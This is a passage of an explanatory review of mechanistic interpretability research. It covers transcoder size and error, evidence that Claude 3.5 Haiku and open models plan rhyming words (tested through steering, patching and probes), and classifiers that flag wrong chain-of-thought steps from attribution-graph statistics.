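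The other obvious remedy is a larger transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million features for the 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Haiku. The larger transcoders had lower error, and their features scored higher on automated ratings of interpretability. They also trained for longer, so the benefit isn't due to size alone. Graph scores rose too, but by less with each increase in size. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped more than adding features.

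Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much text, they estimate about 3,800 hours.

Larger transcoders were also no better at matching how the original model responds to changes. In tests on the 18-layer model, transcoders of all sizes matched the direction of the response about equally well, with signs of a slight decline in the largest, but the larger ones made worse errors in its magnitude. A larger transcoder can therefore leave less unexplained on the original prompt and still predict the effects of changes less reliably. This, along with the narrower features of larger transcoders, makes it doubtful that scaling alone will remove the problem.

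### No scores by subject

There appears to be no published comparison of replacement scores by subject, so it is unclear whether error nodes are more common in graphs for math or fiction than in graphs for factual questions.

Ameisen and colleagues averaged their scores over 260 short pieces of text from the Pile, a large public collection, after removing its books. Their published sample includes patent language and what looks like film dialogue, but removing the books excluded most published fiction. They also list simple prompts they used while developing the method, such as "5 + 3 =" and "The opposite of 'hot' is", but they don't group scores by prompt type. Scores from separate papers can't fill this gap because they come from different models, transcoders and pruning settings. For instance, Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.77 for "The opposite of 'large' is" in GPT-2,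 which can't be compared with a score for a sum in the 18-layer model.

Anyone could use the open tools to make the comparison on a single model. The prompts would need to be similar in length, and the model about equally confident of the next token in each subject. Without these controls, a lower score for fiction might only mean that the next word in a story is harder to predict.

Confidence probably matters. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a model's computation is needed to reproduce its output, without using transcoders. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 short Wikipedia passages. Starting from the output, they added connections in order of estimated importance and switched off everything else.

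About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token. Using 1% recovered 40 to 60% of the total probability, and getting closer to the full set of probabilities took many more connections. Recovery also took more connections when the model was uncertain and when words were rarer.

An uncertain prediction may therefore depend on many small contributions, which are harder to fit into a readable graph. The model can confidently predict one token for the capital of Texas, but the first digit of a cosine it can't calculate could be any of ten, and the next word of a story often has many more plausible options. The evidence is only indirect for attribution graphs, since Kervadec and colleagues counted connections between layers and attention heads and didn't measure transcoder error.

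## Writing a rhyming couplet: planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A rhyme usually limits the next word far more than a story does, so researchers have something definite to look for in an attribution graph of verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most likely token at each step.

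The second line has to make sense as well as rhyme. A model could improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only when the last word is due. Or it could plan, picking one or more possible last words first and writing a line that leads to one of them. Improvising seems the natural guess for a model that produces one token at a time, and the researchers expected it too. They thought features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would jointly promote "rabbit" at the end of the line.

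### From "rabbit" back to the newline

The graph traced back from "rabbit" has important parts on the newline token between the first line and the second. Features at "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", which activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features have positive edges to "say 'rabbit'" features at the last position before the rhyme, which raise the probability of "rabbit".

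The full graph is messier, with other groups of features that promote earlier sounds in the word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". One late feature is typically active just before "rabbit" but lowers the probability of that token, while raising the probability of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues often see such features in late layers, including one that makes "Austin" less likely on the Dallas prompt. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

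The researchers call a feature a planned-word feature because it can be active on the newline, well before the word is due. Such features aren't specific to planning, since a similar one for "green", taken from another poem, responds to the word in all sorts of text, including misspellings. The graph from "rabbit" therefore doesn't prove that Haiku planned the word. After reading "grab it", Haiku might represent similar-sounding words without using them. The edges to "say 'rabbit'" suggest that it does use them, but those edges belong to the replacement model, so the researchers then steered Haiku itself.

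### Steering at different positions

Suppressing the planned words or the rhyme features at the newline, or injecting different ones, strongly changed the probability of the last word. The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each position in turn. This intervention affected the last word only at the newline.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates three claims in this result: that steering works at a single position, that this position is the newline, and that the newline holds a representation of the planned word before the line begins. The first claim alone would fit improvisation. If steering worked only just before the last word, the injected feature might simply be pushing "green" into the output. In Haiku the effective position was several words earlier, which is why the test counts as evidence of planning. (Jacopin did not find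 this effect at the newline in small open models, though Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, changed the rhyme by steering larger ones.)

The test shows where Haiku reads its candidate words from on this poem, but the lack of effect at other positions doesn't show that they hold no information about the rhyme. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the newline, so elsewhere there was little to suppress, and any effect had to come almost entirely from the injected "green" feature. An injection also can't affect the last word unless later attention heads read from the position where it was made, except at the final position, where it acts directly on the next token. Jacopin also points out that the original paper documents no steering strength, so a reader can't tell whether stronger steering elsewhere would have worked.

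### The graph traced from "like"

The model could still hold the planned word at the newline without using it until the end of the line. To check, Lindsey and colleagues traced a second graph from an earlier word, "like". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". In effect, the comparison lets the line connect the man's hunger to a rabbit.

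When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku replaced this transition with one that suited "habit". They also let Haiku rewrite the whole line under steering, drawing 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each last word came up. Haiku restructured the sentence to lead to the new word.

Changing the features on the newline changed the words in the middle of the line, which is evidence that Haiku plans. The first graph could not show this, because the newline could hold a forecast of the last word without that forecast influencing anything. Lindsey and colleagues describe this planning as working backward from a goal, as Haiku did when it chose a cosine to fit the user's answer.

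### Injecting a word into 25 poems

All of this concerns one couplet. For a broader test, the researchers took a random sample of 25 poems and injected the "rabbit" and "green" features. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They published some of the successes, including these:

| First line | Second line with "rabbit" injected | Second line with "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
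| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |

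Without steering, Haiku rhymed all three couplets. None of the steered lines rhymes, so the injected word overrode the rhyme. The pages that "hop and bounce" are a good sign that the model was writing towards the rabbit and didn't just add it at the end. Oddly, the line about the hare is counted as a success although it doesn't end in "rabbit", so either the successes were slightly overcounted or the feature represents the animal more than the word.

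The test shows that features on the newline can determine the last word in many poems, but it provides little evidence of how often Haiku chooses its last words this way without steering. The 70% rate is also imprecise. If the researchers tried both features on every poem, it represents 35 lines out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 81%.

### Effects that constrained patching guarantees

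Lindsey and colleagues steered the couplet with constrained patching, the method they had used on the Dallas prompt. It guarantees that some of a graph's predictions will hold. Researchers need such a method because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and they have to decide how to change all those contributions at once.

Adding a feature's contributions at several layers while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the MLP output at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, and that in the original model layer 3 produces its 1 in response to layer 2. If a researcher adds 1 at both layers, layer 3 also responds to the addition at layer 2, so the total change is 3 instead of 2.

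Constrained patching avoids this. The researchers choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what each MLP in the range would output if the feature had its new value. They fix the MLPs at those outputs, so no MLP in the range can react to the change. After the last layer of the range, the model runs normally.

Suppose, with invented layer numbers, that the rhyme features are in layer 3, the "rabbit" features in layer 6 and the "say 'rabbit'" features in layer 15. A researcher suppresses the rhyme features with a range that ends at layer 6, keeping attention patterns fixed:

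| Prediction from the graph | Could the experiment contradict it? |
|---|---|
| The "rabbit" features weaken through their direct edge from the rhyme features | No. The edge was calculated from the same fixed weights that the experiment uses |
| The "say 'rabbit'" features then weaken too | Yes. Haiku might not use this path, or other mechanisms might outweigh it |
| Haiku's last word changes | Yes |

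Ameisen and colleagues say that the first kind of effect comes "for free" and that the knock-on effects are the real test of an experiment. A diagram in which every group of features drops as predicted can therefore look more convincing than it should. The poem results largely avoid this problem because the most important ones are changes in what Haiku wrote.

The choice of layer matters because a short range includes only part of what the feature writes, while a long one blocks the feature's indirect effects through other features in the range. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" work mainly through features for parts of the acronym in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of steering on "Analytics" to level off as the range approached layer 13, then shrink as the range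 covered more of those later features.

Keeping only the range with the largest effect, as they typically do, is a fair way to find out whether a path exists, but it tends to overstate how much the path matters. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range so that knock-on effects can occur there, but each round of recalculation adds transcoder error.

The choice of strength is similarly ad hoc. Researchers often inject a feature at well above its usual activation, just as they push suppressed features below zero. In the acronym example, reversing the group for "say _A" had only a minor effect, and the effect became clear only when the researchers multiplied the group's activation by −5. That group contained a single feature, while the group for "say D_" contained six. A large steering factor may therefore mean that a group is small or incomplete, and a planned word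 could well have more features than the researchers found. But an activation that never occurs naturally may also have effects that the original feature doesn't have.

### Poems with no visible plan

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They give two possible reasons, which look the same in the graphs. The transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, in which case the plan is hidden in an error node on the newline. Or Haiku may sometimes find its rhyme only at the end of the line, without planning it.

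The 25-poem test makes a hidden plan a little more plausible. Injected words worked in 70% of cases, while a planned word was visible in only about half of poems. If the two sets of poems were similar, some injections must have succeeded on poems where no planned word was visible, so Haiku can apparently read a last word from the newline in those poems too. But Haiku might be able to follow a plan that a researcher supplies without making one itself.

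A feature like "green" is also active when the model reads the word, so one could check whether the transcoder has such a feature for the poem's actual last word. If it does, and the feature is inactive on the newline, a gap in the transcoder's dictionary becomes a less likely explanation. A gap is still possible, because the transcoder might have split the word into several features and missed the one Haiku uses when planning.

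One could also check whether visible plans are more common for frequent words than for rare ones, as expected if missing features hide some plans. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. Its open transcoders had distinct groups of features for rhymes, which the paper attributes to the amount of poetry and nursery rhyme on the web, but none for types in computer code or for cooking. The paper argues that the method therefore can't look for plans about code or cooking, and that the missing features are not evidence that the models don't make such plans.

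### The rest of the line

Haiku's second line has seven words, and the case study describes graphs for two of them. It has none for "hunger" or "starving", though both seem to be fairly deliberate choices. The carrot, the rabbit or both may have led Haiku to write "hunger". Resampling the line shows that its structure depends on the plan, but doesn't show how Haiku builds that structure word by word.

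The graph from "rabbit" also treats everything before that word as given, including "like a starving". By then, "habit" would make an odd ending. Haiku may have partly chosen between the two candidates while writing the line, as each new word made one ending more natural than the other. If so, Haiku has something closer to a shortlist than a decision at the newline. Lindsey and colleagues say that it seems to hold several alternatives in parallel.

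Frozen attention also hides why heads at later positions attend to the newline, even though the graphs show information travelling from it to those positions. The "rabbit" features promote a comparison just before "like" and "rabbit" itself just before the last word, so something must signal when the rhyme is due. That signal could be the rhythm of the line, or the fact that "a starving" needs a noun. If it works by changing where the heads attend, an ordinary graph leaves it out. Researchers could look for it with QK attribution by listing the features at "starving" that match features on the newline.

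The newline may simply be a convenient place to store information. Lindsey and colleagues have seen models keep important information on punctuation and line breaks in other tasks, such as features for harmful requests on the newlines after a user's message. This makes the location less surprising, but it doesn't explain how later positions retrieve that information.

Choosing the last word of a line in advance is about the simplest plan a writer can make. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of features could cover more complex plans. They suppose that features combine to represent these plans, but they don't know how. A plan for a plot or a joke might not appear in a graph as anything a person could label.

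### Words that rhyme with "bent"

It is also unclear whether the rhyme features in a graph show the model's own method. For "bent", the "-nt", "-en", "-es" and "-ent" features could be separate clues that the model combines, or they could be pieces of one representation that the transcoder has split up. This example is from the joint post by Lindsey and colleagues, who take most of their examples from small open models and don't say that this one comes from Haiku.

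Combining clues could certainly work. In this invented example, each feature adds 3 to the score of words with its ending and 1 to words that share only the vowel sound:

| Word | From "-nt" | From "-en" | From "-es" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ten | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| yes | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| hunt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

"Sent" ranks highest even though no feature here represents the rhyme. Haiku's addition features work in much the same way, through overlapping clues, and researchers have found similar clues in neurons without using a transcoder. The Haiku couplet is somewhat similar too. Its "eet/it/et" feature covers a looser rhyme than the one with "grab it", and other features supply the "ab".

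Ordinary feature splitting also doesn't explain the "bent" features well. It should divide "-ent" words into narrower groups, perhaps verbs and nouns, but the "-en" and "-es" features cover words that don't rhyme with "bent", such as "ten" and "yes".

A different kind of artifact fits better. The model may represent sounds along a continuous range, with "-ent", "-en" and "-es" close together, and the transcoder may have divided this range into overlapping features. A word near a boundary would then activate several features, even though the model had only one representation of its sound. A transcoder might divide the helix of numbers in a similar way.

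Training several transcoders of different sizes on the same model would be more informative than suppressing the "-nt" features, which would damage the rhyme under either account. If the pieces change from one transcoder to the next, they probably come from the transcoder. If they recur, they more likely reflect the model's own method, though transcoders trained in the same way could share a bias.

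## Looking for planned words in open models

Outside researchers can't run the "rabbit" experiments on Haiku, so several groups have looked for the same behaviour in open models. Most could change an upcoming rhyme by steering the model, but they disagree about whether the model also chooses the words before the rhyme to lead up to it.

### Two conditions for latent planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen say that a model engages in latent planning if one of its internal representations causes it both to write a particular word or concept at some position beyond the next token (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning).

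For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next with or without that representation, so the representation meets only the first condition.

Much earlier work relied on probes, small classifiers used to predict a later word from a model's internal activity. Hanna and Ameisen consider this too weak to show planning. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens even though the model doesn't need to plan.

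### "An" before "accountant"

The simplest test of backward planning is whether a model chooses "a" or "an" to fit the word it will write next. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions like this, of which 105 call for "an". They also wrote 360 short subtraction stories, in which the number of animals left determines whether the model should write "is" or "are". They tested Qwen-3 models, using per-layer transcoders for sizes up to 14 billion parameters.

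| Qwen-3 size | Writes "an" where needed | Writes "is" where needed | Features for the planned noun on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | never | fails | very few |
| 4B | sometimes | just below chance | many when right, fewer when wrong |
| 8B | more often than 4B | always | many when right, fewer when wrong |
| 14B | over 80% of the time | always | many in both cases |

The small models can do the subtraction but don't use the result to choose the verb. When given the wrong verb, they still complete the sentence with the right number, producing "there are 1 dog".

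The attribution graphs suggest how the 14B model chooses between "a" and "an". Features for "accountant" activate features that promote words starting with "acc", and these activate features that promote "an". When a model correctly wrote "an", more of the graph's influence passed through the planned-noun features than when it failed. That share was never large, probably because much of the influence supports articles in general.

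Steering then tested whether the features matter in the original model. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely on prompts a model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely on prompts it had got wrong, while multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models write by default.

The "accountant" feature seems to exert much of its influence on "an" through the intermediate features in the graph, rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the steering with all the other features frozen, the effects were much weaker.

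The five-fold boost also worked in the 4B and 8B models. They apparently have the necessary connections but often don't activate the noun features enough. In a similar test with Spanish articles, no model wrote "la" more than 60% of the time when it was needed, and steering had little effect because few planned-noun features were active.

### A rhyme found late in the line

To test longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 rhyming couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound. The researchers then traced graphs from the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model.

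In the larger models, there is little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Towards the end of that line, features for being near the end of a line become active, and the rhyme features that were active at the end of the first line become active again. The "near end of line" features are a good candidate for the signal that a rhyme is due, which the Haiku graphs didn't identify.

However, the graphs freeze attention, so the researchers needed experiments to show that these features make the model look back at the first line. When they strengthened the features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Suppressing the features cut rhyming in the same models from 100% (the researchers had chosen couplets that rhymed) to below 20%. The researchers also identified the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most under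 suppression. Redirecting only that attention to the start of the text also reduced rhyming, though by less.

The test for planning was to suppress the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activate those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they meet the condition for forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed by more than random sampling would explain.

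To test whether the steered lines prepared for the new rhyme better than the original lines did, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both and let the steered model finish each. The model produced the new rhyme equally often from both, so they found no strong backward planning.

The rewritten lines in Haiku's steered couplets seem to lead naturally to their endings, but the Qwen-3 results show that changed words alone are weak evidence of planning. Giving a steered Haiku both versions of a line to finish would be a useful further test.

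Some of the 14B model's graphs contain hints of shorter plans, such as a feature for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". When the researchers steered with such features on sentences from simple children's stories, the model sometimes led up to the feature's word, as in "had a recurring dream". But even the 14B model produced the word, adapted the preceding words and stayed coherent in only about 10% of cases.

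### A small model that plans code but not a couplet

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test for Gemma-2-2B. They used features from sparse autoencoders but no attribution graph. To count as planning, a feature must promote a specific later word. Suppressing the feature early must also change the next token, change the words in between and remove the planned word from the text.

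Given Haiku's line about the carrot, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features passed the test. The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step, where clues about its sound combined with clues about compulsion, such as "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku.

The same model does sometimes plan when writing code. Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13 of the 60 programming tasks it solved and improvisation in 11, and couldn't classify the other 36 as either. In one task, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma before the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket and left out the rule.

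The version of Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It also planned, but sometimes towards the wrong token. In one case it had two competing plans for a formula, and suppressing the wrong one produced the correct answer.

One couplet is weak evidence that Gemma-2-2B never plans rhymes. The test also looks for plans to write a particular word, so it could miss a plan to end the line with a certain sound, such as "-it".

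### A more generous measure

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes. They tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and used neither graphs nor transcoders. To steer from one rhyme to another, they took the difference between a model's average activity on lines with each ending:

v = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

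They computed each average from 85 lines and tested on 20 others, with 50 completions per line. In each test, they added v to the residual stream at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, but it would also work in a model that improvises, choosing a rhyme only when it needs one. Such a model would use the first line's last word to choose the rhyme, and steering has in effect changed that word. The case for planning therefore depends on a second measure, which tests the rhyming line itself.

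To test whether a model had built its second line toward the rhyme, Maar and colleagues showed it that line without the first line or the last word, and had it fill in the missing word. One line, written to rhyme with "brick", was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model had built the line to end in an "-ick" word, it should choose such a word more often than chance even when it can't see "brick". All the models completed their lines with the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines steered toward a new rhyme showed a similar pattern for that rhyme.

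The two tests differ in sensitivity, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Qwen-3 result. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering, which strongly favored the new rhyme regardless of the words in the middle of the line. A modest contribution from those words would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, which made their test more sensitive.

Their measure may count rhymes that the model didn't plan, though. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which could end in "light" because of its subject. A steering vector could also encode some of this subject matter along with the sound. Repeating the test on first lines that differ only in a final synonym, such as "fright" and "fear", would help separate the effects of sound and subject matter.

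Maar and colleagues also steered answers to simple questions from one noun to another, such as from "eye" to "heart". In all 23 models, the choice between "a" and "an" shifted to match the new noun. This seems to show more planning in small models than the Qwen-3 experiments did, where the smallest models always wrote "a". But the steering vector might push directly towards the right article, a possibility Hanna and Ameisen tested by freezing the other features.

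### Which position the model reads

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used pairs of first lines ending in synonyms, such as "fright" and "fear". They used activation patching to copy the whole residual stream at one position from the model's run on one line into its run on the other. They then counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the first line from the copied run. The table gives the results for patching all layers at once, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

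| Family | Model sizes | New rhyme after patching the last word (%) | New rhyme after patching the newline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1, 15, 42, 53, 63, 76 | 7, 2, 7, 2, 7, 1 |
| Gemma-3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 37, 78, 90, 85 | 1, 0, 0, 67 |
| Llama-3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 59, 87, 79, 75 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B takes the rhyme from the newline. Patching one layer at a time showed that the last word of the first line loses its influence around layer 30, while the newline gains it, with an effect that peaks at 63%. Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are imprecise, but the contrast with the other models is very large.

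Size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3 70B doesn't use the newline. Ma and Rui could still use probes to predict the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of each family. Qwen3-32B and the large Llama model hold information at the newline that they don't seem to use, which supports Hanna and Ameisen's objection to relying on probes.

In Gemma-3-27B, attention heads carry information about the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the newline. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, but patching five together did. When the researchers patched only the information those five heads carried from the last word, 57% of the second lines changed their rhyme, nearly as many as when they patched the whole residual stream at the best layer.

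Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. These are the open models most similar to Haiku, though mainly in where they store the rhyme. Patching the newline shows that the model uses rhyme information from that position, but not that it has selected a word such as "rabbit" there or builds the line around it.

### Why a graph might show no plan

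As with Haiku's poems, a graph may show no planned word because the model has no plan or because the transcoder missed the plan. The word may also be missing because the rhyme stays in the first line until attention retrieves it.

A model's output alone can sometimes show whether it planned ahead. A model that writes "there are 1 dog" hasn't fitted its verb to the number, regardless of what its transcoder has learned. A successful rhyme is weaker evidence of planning because a model can find a rhyming word at the last moment.

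Patching the whole residual stream also moves whatever the transcoder would have left in error nodes, so the negative newline results for Qwen3 and Llama-3 can't be due to a poor transcoder. But the last word still held the original rhyme during the patching, and the model might have used that instead of the newline. In Gemma-3-27B, Maar and colleagues found that blocking attention to either the last word or the newline left rhyming and planning largely intact, while blocking attention to both did not. Blocking attention to the last word in Qwen3 would show whether the model can use the newline when it can't use the last word.

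Hanna and Ameisen tested for hidden intermediate steps with Chinese measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and must match the noun that follows. The graphs contained features for the upcoming noun, such as "bird", but often no feature for the particular measure word. When the researchers swapped the noun features between ten sentences, the weakest model produced the expected measure word in about 20% of cases and the strongest in 52%.

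With the other features frozen, the effects were about half as large. The rest of the effect must have come through later MLP layers, even where the graph had no suitable feature. Some of the steps missing from the graph were probably in the model. The same may be true of the subtraction stories, where features for 1 were more common than features for larger numbers. Hanna and Ameisen can't tell whether Qwen-3 lacks the others or the transcoders missed them.

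Freezing attention should hide less in Gemma-2-9B than in Qwen-3, because attention also works differently in the two models. In Qwen-3, the "near end of line" features change where the heads attend, so a graph with frozen attention omits the trigger for the rhyme. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line. Giving only these heads their outputs from a steered run reproduced 59 to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. Their attention hardly changed, but they influenced the next word at only a few points, usually late in the line.

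### Stories and longer poems

Of these experiments, a small one by Hanna and Ameisen is the closest to fiction. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for another sentence that introduced an animal. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted Llama-3 8B's choice of animal fairly well. The researchers then replaced all the model's activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to that animal, and most kept the original.

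So the information the probe found had little effect on the choice. The stories may also have required no backward planning, since "a small, curious" can describe a rabbit as well as a fox. But the models could have stored their choice at several positions, and this experiment changed only one.

Ma and Rui found even less evidence of planned words in general text. From a single position, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. This is only weak evidence against planning in prose, because a writer may know what will happen without having chosen the words. They list prose as a subject for future work.

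None of these studies tested whether a model plans the rhyme scheme of a whole poem, the punchline of a joke or the ending of a story. Couplets are easier to study than plot twists because the plan concerns one word, its position is known and a pronouncing dictionary can check the result. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing a graph back from a direction in the model's activity that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request, instead of from one token. To do this for a story, researchers would first have to find a direction that represents its ending.

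Researchers would also need a way to judge whether the earlier text prepares for that ending. Hanna and Ameisen found Claude's judgments of this unreliable even for single words, so they had to read 100 examples per model themselves.

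## Scoring the steps of worked solutions by their graphs

Most of the studies so far relied on people reading graphs or their features, which limits how many cases a study can include. A computer can instead reduce each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features it contains, and look for patterns across thousands of graphs. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used such numbers to predict which steps of a model's written reasoning are wrong. They wanted to know whether errors leave a recognizable pattern in the graph. They don't offer the method as a practical checker, because building a graph for every step is far too slow.

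### From a graph to a prediction

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a per-layer transcoder for each of its MLP layers. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active on a token. They let the model write out its solutions, built one pruned graph per step with circuit-tracer, and took three kinds of measures from it:

| What the measures describe | Examples |
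|---|---|
| The graph as a whole | Number of active features; probability of the most likely next token |
| Its nodes | Average and maximum activation; influence of error nodes; number of features in each layer |
| Its connections | Density (the share of possible edges that are present); path lengths; how much influence runs through a few hubs |

A gradient boosting classifier then learned from these numbers to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. This kind of classifier adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the mistakes of the trees before it. None of its inputs records what a feature represents. They might record that a graph contains 600 features, but not that one of them is for multiplication.

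### Labelling the steps

The solutions covered three tasks: evaluating Boolean expressions (combinations of "True" and "False" with "and", "or" and "not"), evaluating arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and solving grade-school word problems from GSM8K, a public test set. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged whether each step was correct.

For the first two tasks, the researchers added an automatic check. After each step, they asked the original model to restate the remaining expression, and a program tested whether the expression's value had changed. They kept only the steps on which the judge and the program agreed. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a later step can be a correct calculation from a wrong number.

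The word problems had no automatic check, so their labels are less certain. Four of the researchers labelled about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps by hand. They agreed with each other on 87% of the steps and with the judge on 84%. Most disagreements were about steps that came after a first error, and the final data leave those steps out. Still, incorrect steps are rare, so if the judge wrongly marked just 2% of the word-problem steps as incorrect, these would make up about 30% of the steps labelled incorrect.

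### How well the classifier did

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen incorrect step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. It is given here as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Share labelled incorrect | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
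| AUROC, graph classifier | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| AUROC, best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| AUROC, best probe on the model's internal activity | 53.6 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors | 79% | 37% | 80% |

The best baselines were simple measures computed from the model's scores for the next token. The graph classifier beat them on every task, by a wide margin in arithmetic. The Boolean result is the least certain because the test set (a fifth of the data) contained only about 50 incorrect steps, so the score could easily be off by eight points in either direction.

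Even the arithmetic score would produce many false alarms. Out of 10,000 steps, about 120 would be wrong, and catching 114 of them would require flagging about 3,660 correct steps too.

The probes seem to be a weak baseline. Zhao and colleagues trained them on activity averaged over the whole step and chose the layer that worked best. For Boolean expressions and word problems, that was layer 0, the token embeddings, so the probes could use which tokens the step contained but nothing the model had computed from them.

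Other researchers have had much more success with probes. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a model's three-digit additions were correct. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a linear probe to predict whether whole solutions would reach a wrong answer, and scored 81 on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but these results make it doubtful that detecting an error requires a graph.

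Zhao and colleagues also had no baseline that used a step's wording or length. If incorrect steps were more often multiplications, and multiplications activated more features, a classifier could do well by recognizing multiplication. The classifier kept its lead when the researchers tested arithmetic problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately, so it wasn't only telling long problems from short ones. But it could still have been relying on differences between kinds of step within a problem.

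### A graph of what comes next

The researchers traced each graph from the last token of a finished step. If the step ends with "7 * 14 = 98", the graph shows how the model predicts the token after 98. By then, any mistake in the step is already in the text the model is reading. The graph can include features from the positions where the model made the mistake only if they influence the next token. The classifier may therefore be detecting how the model responds to a mistake more than how the model came to make it.

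Zhao and colleagues also tried tracing from the end of the previous step, before the model had written anything wrong. The score fell from 75.9 to 68.7 for Boolean expressions and from 92.5 to 86.0 for arithmetic. They suggest that the evidence of a failed computation keeps accumulating until the step is complete. But for word problems, the score was 70.3 before the step and 70.2 after it. Some of the signal found before a step may reflect how hard that step is.

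How the graph's nodes are connected seems to matter less than the study's emphasis on structure suggests. The arithmetic score dropped only to 90.9 without the measures of connections, and to 88.3 without the measures of nodes. The measures overlap, so these small drops don't show how well each kind would do alone. A logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of all the measures, scored 76.4, 89.5 and 73.8 on the three tasks. This was about as good as gradient boosting, so most of the signal apparently comes from individual measures being high or low rather than from complicated combinations of them.

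### From one task to another

If errors had a common pattern, a classifier trained on one task should find errors in another. Zhao and colleagues tested this for every pair of tasks:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
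| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

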